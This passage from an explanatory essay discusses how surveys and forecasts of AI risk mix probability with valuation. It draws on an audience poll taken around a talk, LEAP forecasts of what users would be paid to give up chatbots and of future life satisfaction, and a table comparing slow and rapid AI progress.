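Before the event, 93% of the audience agreed that the risk should be a global priority, but only 57% put its probability at 40% or higher. At least 36% must therefore have agreed while putting the probability below 40%. Their support for action doesn't show how probable they thought the risk was, as with the skeptic who thought 1% and 25% called for the same policy.

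People who knew little about the subject changed their minds most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their probability and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered theirs and none raised it, but ten people are too few to show a pattern.

Like the AI Impacts question about concern, the priority question mixes probability with valuation. Answers may also depend on whether people think governments could prevent a disaster. To isolate a value, the survey would have needed to ask another question, such as how bad human disempowerment would be compared with extinction. Agreement also had little room to rise, since most people strongly agreed before Soares spoke.

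The event had no comparison group, and some people may have felt pressure to give a higher number after hearing the talk. A stronger experiment would randomly assign listeners to a talk covering only evidence about how likely an AI disaster is or a talk covering only how much would be lost. If the second talk raised people's probability estimates, that would be direct evidence that how bad people think an outcome would be can affect how likely they think it is.

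### Forecasting what other people will value

Researchers can also turn a valuation into a factual question by asking forecasters what other people will say or do. LEAP's tenth survey, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026, asked how much American adults who use chatbots would have to be paid to give up AI for a month. The median expert and the median superforecaster both put the average for 2026 at about $450. If AI progress is rapid, they expect it to reach $1,500 in 2030.

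Experiments in 2019 estimated the value of a year of online search at $17,530 and a year of email at $8,414, but the institute warns that the methods differ too much for a direct comparison.

A forecast of $450 doesn't show what the forecaster thinks AI is worth, because the question is about other people. A panelist who never uses chatbots and disapproves of them can still predict $450. The same distinction caused trouble with the 23% in LEAP's first survey, which was a prediction of the panel's votes, not a probability of rapid progress.

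The average is not a typical user's valuation either. If nine people would each give up AI for $50 and a tenth person would need $4,050, the average is $450. Several LEAP respondents expected a few heavy users to raise the average this way. Richer people may also ask for more, even if AI matters no more to them. The payment covers only what users themselves would lose. A student might need $450 to give up a chatbot that classmates also use, yet prefer that nobody in the class had it.

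Forecasters in the survey also predicted average life satisfaction, as measured by a worldwide poll in which people rate their lives from 0 to 10. The average was 5.44 in 2025. Most groups' median forecasts for 2040 were between about 5.5 and 5.6 whether AI progress was slow or rapid, and no median in any scenario was above 6.1. Forecasters pointed out that the average had barely moved during the 2008 financial crisis or the COVID-19 pandemic. Some also expected the new wealth to go to relatively few people, or feared that AI would leave many without a sense of purpose.

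The same panel expected large gains in health and income. The median expert forecast 5% annual economic growth in advanced economies in 2050 under rapid progress, compared with about 2% over the past two decades. These forecasts don't contradict each other, because people may get used to being richer. An average rating also omits some benefits. If AI saves a million people who go on to rate their lives at 5.5, the world average doesn't change, although most people would consider that a benefit.

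So LEAP's experts have done something like the third step of the Denver procedure. The table combines their median forecasts from the ninth and tenth surveys.

| Outcome | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2100 that AI kills over a tenth of humanity within five years | 2% | 10% |
| American life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |

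Two officials could accept every number here and still prefer different columns, because one cares most about avoiding catastrophe and the other about longer lives. Hammond and Adelman's second step would measure how much weight each official gives the three outcomes by asking both to rate imaginary futures that differ only in those outcomes.
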